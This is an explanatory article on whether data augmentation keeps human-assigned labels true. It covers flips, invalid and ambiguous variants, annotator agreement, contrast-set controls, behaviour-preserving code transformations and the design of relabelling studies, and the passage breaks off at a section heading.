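# Testing whether data augmentation preserves the meaning of a human label

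## What a human label says and how augmentation can make it false

Data augmentation means enlarging a machine-learning dataset by altering, rewriting or blending examples that people have already labelled, instead of collecting new ones. The developers of LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters, trained it on distorted copies of their images. In 2012 the developers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, cropped, mirrored and recoloured photographs until their training set was 2,048 times its original size. They credited this with cutting the error rate by over 1%, according to a survey by Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019).

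Augmentation alters a source example, which a person has labelled, to produce a variant. The variant almost always inherits the source's label without a person checking it, because avoiding the expense of more human labelling is a large part of augmentation's appeal. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data* (2023) notes that many popular methods reuse the label even for variants so far from ordinary data that human raters might be unsure of the answer. The inherited label can therefore be false, and nothing in the dataset will show it.

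### A label is an answer to a question

A label records one person's answer to one question about one example. Whether an augmentation keeps the label true can depend on the question. For a photograph of a green banana, the label is "banana" if the question is "Which fruit is this?" and "no" if the question is "Is it ripe?" Shifting the photograph's colours towards yellow makes the second label false but leaves the first true.

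*AlbumentationsX* (Iglovikov, 2026), which describes a software library for altering images, warns that alterations can make a label false and gives several examples, including fruit ripeness. A mirror flip is usually harmless in a road scene but usually wrong for text. Rotation may suit aerial photographs but ruin a dataset of digits. The library applies whatever changes the user lists, so the user has to know whether they suit the task. A change is label-preserving if competent people, asked the original labelling question about the changed image, would still give the original label. A change can therefore be label-preserving only for a given question, not in general.

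The recorded answer may also have been wrong from the start. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, in the way that a survey researcher treats a reply to a questionnaire. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the true label, β is error caused by the item itself, ρ is error from the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ is error from a momentary slip. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" can cause β error because "that can talk" could grammatically describe the cage. An annotator without medical knowledge who repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D adds ρ error, and a tired one who gets an easy question wrong once adds σ error. A second version of the model lets the true label differ from person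 to person, for questions such as whether a comment is hateful.

Because augmentation acts on the item, it can change μ, the true answer, or leave μ unchanged and raise β. For example, if a photo of a dog is heavily blurred, the true answer is still "dog", but more people will get it wrong.

### Three families of change and their two uses

Perturbing means altering details of the source and leaving the rest in place. Rotating a photograph is a perturbation. So is swapping two letters to turn "whale" into "wahle", an example from Pluščec and Šnajder's (2023) survey of methods for text, *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*.

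Rewriting or regenerating produces a new version of the whole example. A common method for text is back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. In one example from the same survey, this changes "used primarily" to "used mostly" in a sentence about tea for Buddhist monks. Image generators do something similar with pictures. These methods can now handle long texts. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 altered question-and-answer examples, in which 89 still had an answer that the new text supported.

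Blending combines two or more sources. The SamplePairing method averages two photographs pixel by pixel and gives the result the label of the first. If the first shows a cat and the second shows a truck, the blend goes into the training set as "cat". The fraction of each source in a blend is its mixing weight, written λ.

Developers use variants as extra training data and to test robustness, which is whether a model still works when its input changes in ways that should not matter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, personas and paraphrases to the questions of standard tests and gave the altered questions to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average scores fell by as much as 21%, and a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

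Such a result is meaningful only if the correct answer to each question stayed the same. If a typo had turned one question into another, a model could answer the new question correctly and be marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues checked for this, mostly with a language model as judge and with three human experts for the four riskiest kinds of change. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information was still there. In training, a false label would instead teach the model a wrong answer.

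### The condition, and the probability that it holds

A little notation makes the claim exact. Let x be the source example, y its recorded label and T the change, so that T(x) is the variant. Let O stand for human judgement: O(x) is the label that competent people would give to x in answer to the original question. The inherited label is true when

O(T(x)) = y

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use the same device in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, which studies inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model. They give O one extra value, ⊥, for inputs to which no label in the task applies. Since nobody can compute O, they approximate it with a panel of people and count the label as changed only if more than 70% of the panel agree on the same new label.

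Even a small change to an image can make its label false. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to 20 of the image's 784 pixels. They also prove that, in general, finding a measure of distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the labelling task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could build a perfect classifier by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour.

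Shorten and Khoshgoftaar call the likelihood that a change keeps the label its "safety". In the notation above,

safety of T = P[O(T(x)) = y]

where the probability runs over the source examples in the dataset and over any random settings of T, such as the angle of a rotation. Safety depends on the task: flips and rotations are generally safe for telling cats from dogs and unsafe for telling 6 from 9. It also depends on strength. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar suggest that a rotation of up to 20 degrees either way can be useful for digits, while larger ones stop preserving the label, and they hold that every image operation will change a label if someone turns it up far enough.

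The strength of a text edit can't be adjusted as smoothly as the angle of an image rotation. As Pluščec and Šnajder point out, replacing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) observes that many researchers now count a change as label-preserving if it keeps the class with high probability, even if not with certainty. This is reasonable if someone estimates that probability. But an average probability can hide large differences between classes. For example, rotating handwritten digits by 180 degrees usually leaves the labels 0 and 8 correct but makes every label of 6 false, because the digit now looks like a 9.

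### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers on augmentation often claim that a change "preserves semantics" or gives "valid" or "realistic" results. These words can mean four different things: people would give the variant the same label, the variant has the same overall meaning, people can recognise it as something the task covers, or it looks natural. The table shows cases where a variant has some of these properties but not others.

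| Source and variant | Labelling question | Same label | Same meaning | Recognisable | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is amateurish" → "the acting is aateurish" | Positive or negative? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "I'm" → "I am" | Does the writer use a contraction? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "The government made a quick decision" → "The judge made a quick decision" | Positive, negative or neutral? | yes | no | yes | yes |
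| Photographed house number 5 → realistic house number 1 | Which digit? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dog on a lawn → crop that shows only grass | Which animal? | no | no | no | yes |

The house number comes from an experiment in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), which defines a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal. In the experiment, a program called Sinvad generated 100 variants of house numbers showing a 5, and two people assessed each one. They agreed on 74 of the images and judged 90% of those valid. Only 9% of the valid images, about six, still showed a 5. Sinvad searches for images that a classifier gets wrong, and changing the digit is an easy way to produce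 them, so the 9% figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary augmentation preserves a label. But it shows that a check on whether images look like proper house numbers can pass almost all of them and miss nearly all the false labels.

Another confusion arises because researchers mean different things by "sameness of meaning". Romanou and colleagues call a change semantics-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. That standard allows them to put a persona or an emotional phrase in front of an arithmetic problem. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making similar changes to text, gives the same sort of addition a low score for preserving meaning, on the grounds that a persona or an emotional stance changes the message. Both positions are defensible. Someone who wants to know whether an inherited label is true needs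 the first property in the table, and evidence about any of the others is indirect.

### Flips, invalid variants and ambiguous variants

One way the condition can fail is a flip, a variant that people would confidently give a different label from its source. The standard example is a 6 turned upside down. Most readers can tell that an upside-down 4 has been turned, but they have no such clue with the 6 and answer 9 without hesitation. For text, *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, gives the example of a program that changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier switched from negative to positive, and this counted as a successful attack, but a human reader would have switched too.

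A variant is invalid, written O(T(x)) = ⊥, if people cannot confidently give it any of the task's labels. The crop that shows only grass is invalid for a question about animals, and so is a picture shifted until the object lies outside the frame. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) points out this risk of shifting.

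The word "ambiguous" is best kept for variants where people disagree about which of the task's labels fits. For example, a 6 rotated partway toward 180 degrees may look like a 6 to some people and a 9 to others. O then has no single value, and asking only one person will make the label look more certain than it is.

*Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) calls it unrealistic to assume that every change preserves the class of every example. It makes the weaker assumption that a change may make an example invalid but will not flip it from one class to another. That may be fair for many photographs, but it is false for digits under rotation, and the generated house numbers also failed by flipping class.

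Ambiguous variants tend to disappear when researchers drop the images on which assessors disagree. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, gave assessors a list of possible classes plus an "invalid" option, which separates flips from invalid images. But they had two assessors per image and, like Riccio and Tonella, left out the images on which the two disagreed. This removed 26 of the 100 Sinvad house number images.

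### Agreement between people, and soft labels

Since O stands for what people would answer, it matters how far people agree. The usual measures of inter-annotator agreement correct for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two people agree on 90 reviews out of 100. If each calls half the reviews positive, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If each calls 90 of them positive, p_e is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44, because two people who nearly always answer "positive" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing answers.

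A low agreement score can reflect ambiguous material as well as careless work. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people marked the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, partly because one annotator skipped about nine sentences in ten and partly because some sentences were open to different readings. For "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", one annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while another chose anger and anticipation and wrote in "determination", and neither is obviously mistaken. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely annotation errors.

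A high agreement score has limits too, since annotators can agree on a wrong label, as Ohman and Koufakou note. With augmentation, the inherited label can be wrong even when annotators agree. People shown upside-down 6s would agree almost perfectly that they were 9s, but every inherited label would still be 6, so their answers also have to be compared with the inherited label y. People sometimes reject the recorded labels of unaltered examples, so this comparison needs a baseline, which is how often the same people reject the labels of the source examples. If they reject one label in ten on the sources, rejecting one in ten on the variants is no evidence of harm.

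A single label discards information when annotators genuinely disagree. A soft label keeps that information by assigning each class a probability, most simply the share of annotators who chose it. If 19 of 20 annotators see a cat and one sees a dog, the soft label is 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected such labels for the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

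Soft labels make the condition stricter. Suppose 19 of 20 people see a cat in the source image, but after blurring only 12 see a cat and 8 see a dog. The most common label is still "cat", so a test that checks only that label will pass the variant, even though the source's soft label now overstates the share who see a cat by 35 percentage points.

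## Stating which changes should keep the label, and proving it where possible

A testable claim that a change preserves the label has five parts: the question the annotators answered, the change, its strength, the classes it applies to, and the result that would count as failure. "Flipping preserves the label" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the labelling question, and O(T(x)) is undefined without one. Researchers should write the claim down before they look at any variants, because it is easy to relax a standard after seeing the results.

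### Writing the claim

*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), which trains a classifier on children's chest X-rays, contains part of such a claim. It mirrors images at random, with a probability of 0.5, on the grounds that the X-rays have no fixed left-right orientation for diagnosis. It also rotates them by up to 15 degrees either way, to match small differences in how patients are positioned. The question, the changes and their strength are all there. The paper simply asserts that the flip is harmless, however, and gives no result that would prove it wrong. A complete claim might read:

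> For the question "Does this chest X-ray show pneumonia?", mirroring the image and rotating it by up to 15 degrees keeps the label, whether it is "yes" or "no". The claim fails if radiologists who cannot see the recorded labels disagree with them at least two percentage points more often on the altered images than on the originals.

The two points are an example, and the right margin depends on what the data is for. The comparison with source images accounts for baseline disagreement. The classes should be named because a change can be safe for one and not for another, as with rotation, which is safe for a 0 but can turn a 6 into a 9. Crops can also harm some classes much more than others, which a later section covers.

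The same flip would be wrong for a different question about the same X-rays. The heart normally lies towards the left of the chest, so mirroring a normal image changes the correct answer to "Is the heart on its usual side?" from "yes" to "no".

A claim also has to cover any text that comes with the image. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a model to find the part of a picture that someone has edited according to a written instruction. Training flipped the pictures and the masks marking the edited areas, but left the instructions unchanged, so an instruction about the object on the left then pointed to the wrong side. About 2.9% of training samples could have this mismatch. The fix was to skip the flip whenever the instruction mentioned a side. A written claim would include this as a condition on when the flip applies.

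### One change, several questions

The table shows how two common changes affect the answers to six questions.

| Labelling question | Left-right flip | Tight crop |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is this animal? | keeps the label | keeps it if enough of the animal remains |
| Which individual cow is this? | can make it invalid | keeps it if the distinctive markings remain |
| Which side is the lesion on? | makes it false unless the lesion is central | can remove the landmarks needed to tell |
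| What does the sign say? | breaks it for almost any text | breaks it if letters are missing |
| What is this surface made of? | keeps the label | usually keeps it |
| How good is the composition? | usually keeps the label | often changes it |

*MOO* (2026) is a dataset for recognising individual cattle from different angles. A cow's coat is different on each side, so mirroring a photograph of its left flank produces what looks like a right flank, but with a pattern that the cow's real right flank doesn't have. Yet the results were very similar when the researchers stopped flipping the side-on training images. A model can sometimes score about as well when some of its training labels are false, so its score is a poor test of whether they are true.

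Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) collected direct evidence about composition in *Grid Anchor based Image Cropping*. They made 106,860 crops from 1,236 photographs, and seven people with experience in photography or art scored each crop from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). About 10% of the crops averaged more than 4, while most were ordinary or poor. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, so the differences in score aren't just noise. One crop scored much lower than its source because it had lost the glow of a sunset. Giving every crop the full photograph's score would therefore create many false labels.

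When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on these scores, they ruled out rotations and vertical flips, which they say can destroy composition. They allowed horizontal flips and changes of colour and brightness. The study didn't test these expert judgements by asking people to score the altered images again.

### A flip that broke a left-right label

In *Deep-Learning-Based Semantic Labeling for 2D Mammography*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2019) used 3,034 mammograms (breast X-rays) to develop a classifier that tells left breasts from right ones. They first cropped out any markers showing the side. Their training program then applied random rotations, crops and horizontal flips, which are standard for photographs. But a horizontal flip makes a left breast look like a right one, and vice versa, so it changes the correct label.

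They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of images, one of a left breast and one of a right breast. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The AUC was 0.74 when training included flips and 0.93 when it didn't. Another classifier, also trained with flips, reached an AUC of 1 at telling apart two standard X-ray views of the breast, a task for which the side of the breast is irrelevant.

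Yi and colleagues stress that they didn't establish why removing the flips helped. The obvious explanation is that a mirrored left breast looks like a right breast but still carries the label "left". *MammoClean (2025)* gives this explanation some support. When its researchers mirrored a random subset of mammograms to imitate datasets with inconsistent orientation, performance fell in nearly all evaluations.

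Sometimes the flip is still usable, because its effect on the label is known. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, studied videos of eye movements in patients with a common form of vertigo. The direction in which the eye twists shows which ear is affected. Since the movements for the two ears are mirror images, the researchers flipped each video and swapped "left" and "right" in its label. The claim then becomes

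O(T(x)) = s(y)

where s swaps the two sides and leaves "normal" unchanged. It needs testing like any other claim, but here a variant fails if people would not give it the swapped label.

### The assumption that bad changes only ruin the example

As mentioned earlier, Ratner and colleagues, in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, dropped the assumption that every change keeps the label. They assumed only that a bad change makes an example invalid instead of flipping it. If T is any sequence of permitted changes, this means that

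O(T(x)) ∈ {O(x), ⊥}

They called ⊥ the "null" class, meaning examples that no longer resemble the data. They reasoned that the usual changes to a photograph almost never turn a plane into a car, though they may well make it unrecognisable. To illustrate this, they searched at random for sequences of changes that would make a trained classifier assign small photographs to a different class. The results rarely looked like the new class, and often didn't look like normal images.

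The weaker assumption, that the only danger is a ruined image, is useful because a program can look for ruined images without any labels. Ratner and colleagues trained one network to choose sequences of changes and another to tell the altered images from ordinary unlabelled ones. The first network learned to choose sequences whose results the second couldn't detect. Training also rewarded it for moving images further from their originals, since otherwise it could have rotated each one left and then right again.

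In one test, the researchers added two shearing operations that ruined almost every handwritten digit, and the network learned to avoid them almost entirely. In another, which classified tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant, they added operations that cut out a tumour, moved or rotated it, and pasted it into healthy tissue. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 53.7% when a program combined these at random with standard changes such as zooming, but was 62.7% when it used learned sequences. Changes that are acceptable separately can do damage together, so a written claim should also specify which combinations it allows.

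The assumption fails when a change can turn a natural example of one class into a natural example of another, as with the upside-down 6. A mirrored left breast looks like an ordinary right breast, so a network that looks for unnatural images is unlikely to reject it. Ratner et al. and Yi et al. used the same mammogram database, but the assumption is much safer when the label describes a tumour than when it says whether the breast is left or right. The assumption can also fail for text. If a program deletes "not" from "The food was not good", the sentence still reads naturally but no longer matches its label.

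### Controls that should flip the label

Suppose that augmentation has changed the correct label of 50 out of 1,000 variants. A check that accepts every variant will be right 95% of the time but miss all 50. To detect this problem, researchers need to run the check on controls, which are examples whose correct labels are known to have changed. If the check finds no changes among the controls, finding none among the real variants isn't evidence that their labels were preserved. This applies whether the check is done by a computer program or a panel of annotators.

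One source of controls is the contrast set, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed as a way to test models. Experts take an example and make small edits that usually change its correct label. Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs x′ that lie within some small distance ε of x:

d(x, x′) < ε, typically with O(x′) ≠ O(x)

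In practice, experts judge the distance instead of calculating it. One example pairs a photograph with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false. In a task about the order of events, replacing "once" with "before" is enough to change the answer. Small edits make good controls because a check can't detect the changed label just from a large difference in the example. The researchers estimate that about a person-week yields 1,000 such examples for many common language tasks.

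Contrast sets are almost the opposite of adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes the model's answer while the correct answer is supposed to stay the same.

Counterfactually revised text works similarly, but uses ordinary workers instead of experts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary edits. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic, partly by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic".

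The controls need checking too. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They also collected revised sentence pairs for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three different workers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

Their results show how controls can expose a weak check. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of revised ones. There are only two labels, so each time it misclassified a revised review, it gave the source review's label. It would therefore have missed about 44% of the flips if used to detect them. Language models have improved greatly since 2019, but the same procedure can test a new one.

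Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, since nobody can label every input near the source. Controls have the same limit when used to test a label check. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that workers may rely on a few simple patterns when they make these edits. A check could therefore learn to detect replaced adjectives but miss a deleted "not". The controls should include the mistakes that the change under test is likely to introduce, such as lost negations for back-translation. They should also include unaltered examples, because a check that rejects everything would catch every flipped label.

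### Labels that a computer can check

For some labels, execution or proof can replace much of the human judgement. The clearest examples are in computer code. For example, a rule might rewrite the condition `!(P && Q)`, meaning "not both P and Q", as `!P || !Q`, meaning "not P, or not Q". If P is false, both versions are true and neither evaluates Q. If P is true, both evaluate Q once and give the opposite of its value. Those are the only cases, which proves that the rule preserves behaviour, even in programs that nobody has tested.

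This rule is one of 51 that Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) use in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* to test programs that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Each rule comes with conditions for its use, which are easy to get wrong. For example, a `for` loop usually increases a counter after each round, and a careless conversion to a `while` loop puts that increase at the end of the loop's body. If the body contains `continue`, which skips to the next round, the program also skips the increase and may run forever.

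Proof isn't always possible. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) note in *Auto-SPT* that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Instead, they run unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the expected output. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tests automatically written changes on programming-contest entries, whose outputs are easy to compare.

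Unless they are checked, changes published as preserving a program's behaviour may alter it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, wanted to use such changes to improve defect detection. They found 28 publications describing 94 changes, and took 39 of these from four publications that shared suitable code. They applied the 39 changes to C and C++ functions labelled as vulnerable or not vulnerable, then examined up to 20 altered functions for each change. They found that 23 of the 39 changes had altered what the program did.

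One faulty change moved the declaration of a variable, `i`, into the first of two loops. The second loop still used `i`, which no longer existed there. Other problems arose because the new dataset contained code the original programmers hadn't planned for, such as functions containing assembly.

A single bad function was enough to exclude a change, so the result doesn't mean that 59% of the altered functions were wrong. It also doesn't prove that the other 16 changes are safe, because a change that breaks one function in 20 has about a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 randomly chosen functions. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered faults may remain and call for a shared collection of changes with proofs of correctness.

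The errors matter because even the 16 remaining changes altered the predictions of two defect-detection models in 49% of cases. If the faulty changes had stayed in, researchers could not have told which altered predictions were mistakes.

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a much better result with 14 changes to Python code. They call two codebases observationally equivalent if, for every possible input, both return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same external effects. If one halts, the other must too.

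They checked this by differential testing, which means running the same tests on two versions of a program and comparing the outcomes. They applied each change separately, at every place where its conditions allowed, to three projects, whose full test suites had 12,994, 10,060 and 19,917 tests. Every test had the same outcome under all 14 changes, in about 600,000 comparisons.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Hort and colleagues moved other people's code to a new setting, while Mahmud and colleagues wrote their own rules for large Python projects and change code only where they can establish that the change is safe. For example, they swap `a + b` only if a program can infer that both values have types for which order doesn't matter. Order does matter for text, because "sun" + "flower" is not the same as "flower" + "sun".

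Mahmud and colleagues describe their tests as evidence, not proof, because test suites don't cover everything. If no test runs a line, changing that line can't affect the test results. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) shows the sort of difference that tests could miss. Its researchers manually checked 63 changes and judged 58 equivalent to the original. The other five altered how the code handles NULL, a value that means "nothing here". In one case, the original program crashed when a name was missing, while the altered version used a default.

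The researchers still counted all five as preserving function, because the inputs in their experiment were never empty files. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but if the labelling question had been "Can a missing name crash this code?", the change would have flipped the label from "yes" to "no".

Exact equivalence also has the advantage of extending to sequences of changes, because if A behaves like B and B behaves like C, then A behaves like C. Mahmud and colleagues use this to prove that any sequence of their changes preserves behaviour, provided that each change does. Claims about images rarely extend to sequences in this way. Rotating an upright 6 by 15 degrees may preserve its label, but after the first rotation it is no longer upright, and 12 rotations turn it into a 9.

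### Why identical behaviour doesn't keep a label such as "readable"

Let b(x) stand for everything that program x does when it runs. If a label depends only on behaviour, there is some function g for which O(x) = g(b(x)). A change that leaves b(x) the same must then leave the label the same:

O(T(x)) = g(b(T(x))) = g(b(x)) = O(x)

The argument works for "Does this function sort a list correctly?" but not for "Is this code readable?", because people judge readability from the program's text, which has changed.

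Several of the changes by Mahmud and colleagues would make code harder to read. One puts `not not` in front of a condition, which has no effect on the program. Another inserts blocks that can never run. A third renames variables, using five random letters when it can't find a suitable synonym. All of them passed every test. Hooda and colleagues had a language model invent stranger changes, such as "Modular Index Obfuscation with Dynamic Range Mapging". That one changed 471 of 1,000 programs, and the changed programs still passed their unit tests, but few reviewers would call them well written.

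The definition of observational equivalence also leaves out running time, so a change could satisfy the definition and still make the label "efficient" false. The problem is even clearer when the label answers "Who wrote this?", because one of the four publications that Hort and colleagues drew on describes changes meant to disguise a program's author while keeping its behaviour. The same problem arises when people compare two programs and choose the better one, as the section on preference labels discusses. For all these questions, passing the tests rules out one way for the label to become false, but someone still has to read the code to check for others.

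## Asking people to label the variants

When a label depends on human judgement, the most direct test is relabelling, which means asking people the original labelling question about the variants and comparing their answers with the inherited labels. The result depends heavily on which variants people see, what else they see, and which answers they can give.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about short reviews altered by nine published attacks. These attacks are programs that replace words until a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive and negative, changes its answer. The replacements should leave the correct label unchanged, but in more than a quarter of cases readers gave the opposite label. This section uses the study as its main example because it shows both the usual precautions and what happens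 when one is missing.

### Choosing the variants

A purely random sample may contain few variants from a rare class or a strong setting, so researchers may miss a rare, harmful change among common, harmless ones. To prevent this, they can group the variants by class, change and strength, and sample from every group.

Dyrmishi and colleagues generated 25,283 altered texts from film reviews and Yelp business reviews. They grouped the texts by attack and by the share of words replaced, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%. They then randomly selected up to 50 from each group, for a total of 3,168 texts.

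Sampling equally from each group distorts the overall average, so the results need reweighting. Suppose 90% of a dataset's variants come from expanding contractions, which keeps the label 99% of the time, and 10% come from deleting words, which keeps it 70% of the time. The true rate for the dataset is 96.1%, but a sample with equal numbers of each would give 84.5% before reweighting.

Asthana and colleagues attacked only the toxic comments in their three datasets of abusive comments, because people rarely try to make harmless comments look toxic. That makes sense for a study of attackers, but it doesn't show whether an edit can make a harmless comment offensive, which someone augmenting the data would also need to know.

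The sample should also come from all the variants that will go into the dataset, not just those that fool a classifier. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared successful and failed attacks on film reviews in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. According to human readers, 82% of the reviews altered by an attack called BAE kept their sentiment when the attack fooled the classifier, compared with 97% when it failed. For another attack, Genetic, the figures were 86% and 98%. As with the generated house numbers described earlier, studies of successful attacks, including the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, therefore probably find more flips than ordinary augmentation would cause.

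Researchers should remove duplicates before they sample. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, made up to 15 variants of each source text and found that about 80% of their back-translations were duplicates. A variant identical to its source automatically keeps the label, and a second copy of another variant adds no new evidence. Suppose a program makes 1,000 variants, of which 800 are copies of their sources and 60 of the other 200 have false labels. The label is true for 94% of all the variants, but for only 70% of those that differ from their sources. Cegin and colleagues removed duplicates before checking labels, so duplicates didn't inflate their results.

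### Mixing in unaltered examples

A relabelling study needs some unaltered examples to provide the baseline described earlier. The next section explains how to correct for it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each person five altered and five original texts in random order. They used no original that was the source of an altered text in the study. Otherwise people might have recognised a review they had just read and repeated their earlier answer, or compared the two versions to find the altered words. The researchers explained in the questionnaire that a program had changed some of the texts. This may have made people suspicious, but the suspicion would have affected how they read the originals too.

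*The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of why the baseline matters. The researchers used language models to paraphrase statements of social stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the results. The Russian speakers found language errors in 7 of 80 paraphrase pairs. Three of their complaints were about a dash in sentences that came word for word from the original dataset, and the researchers would have blamed the paraphrasing for these if they had not looked at the originals.

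### Hiding the inherited label

An annotator who sees the inherited label may accept it without much thought, which would make almost any augmentation look safe. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured a similar effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, five people tagged each of 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some people worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4.

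Only 40% of the tags GPT-4 had picked were also chosen by a majority of annotators working without suggestions. When the form suggested GPT-4's tags, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how it presented them. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when working unaided and 38% when the form had already highlighted them. The tag "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotations to 19 when people saw suggestions as text. Agreement rose because everyone saw the same suggestions, so it doesn't show that the labels were more reliable, as greater agreement normally would suggest.

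GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time either. People averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

The tags were subjective, so the effect may be smaller for an easy question such as which digit an image shows. But the purpose of a relabelling study is largely to find doubtful variants, and a visible label is most likely to sway people on those.

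By contrast, a much smaller study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), suggests that seeing a model's labels has little effect on annotators. Two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, then labeled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the labels visible for another 160 texts. This is weak evidence that visible labels are harmless, because there were only two annotators. Both had also already seen how the model used the labels, whereas Schroeder and colleagues used separate groups of people.

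A compromise is to show the label after the annotator has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies texts by what they reveal about the speaker, does this with a model's labels. The second look helps because people overlook things, and for many of the paper's labels, routine annotation had found only about half of the examples it should have. A relabelling study can reveal the inherited label in the same way, as long as researchers record both answers and calculate the flip rate from the first.

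Asking people to approve or reject a label causes another problem if one answer takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. People who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors, and bonus payments had no consistent effect. A form that requires an explanation only when someone rejects a label would probably raise the apparent preservation rate in the same way. Asking for a fresh label avoids this, because every answer takes one click.

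### Offering "none of these" and "cannot tell"

Without these options, people have to guess when no label fits. Suppose 80 out of 100 altered reviews keep their labels and the other 20 are gibberish. If the form allows only "positive" and "negative", about half of the guesses will match the inherited label. The study will then report about 90 preserved labels and 10 flips, even though no labels flipped and 20 reviews were gibberish.

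"None of these" is for variants that clearly show something outside the task, such as a house number that has turned into a letter. "Cannot tell" is for blurred pictures, garbled sentences and anything else the annotator can't decide. Neither means the same as "neutral", which is a real label in some sentiment tasks. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only "positive" and "negative", which makes some of their results harder to interpret.

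### Choosing annotators and checking their attention

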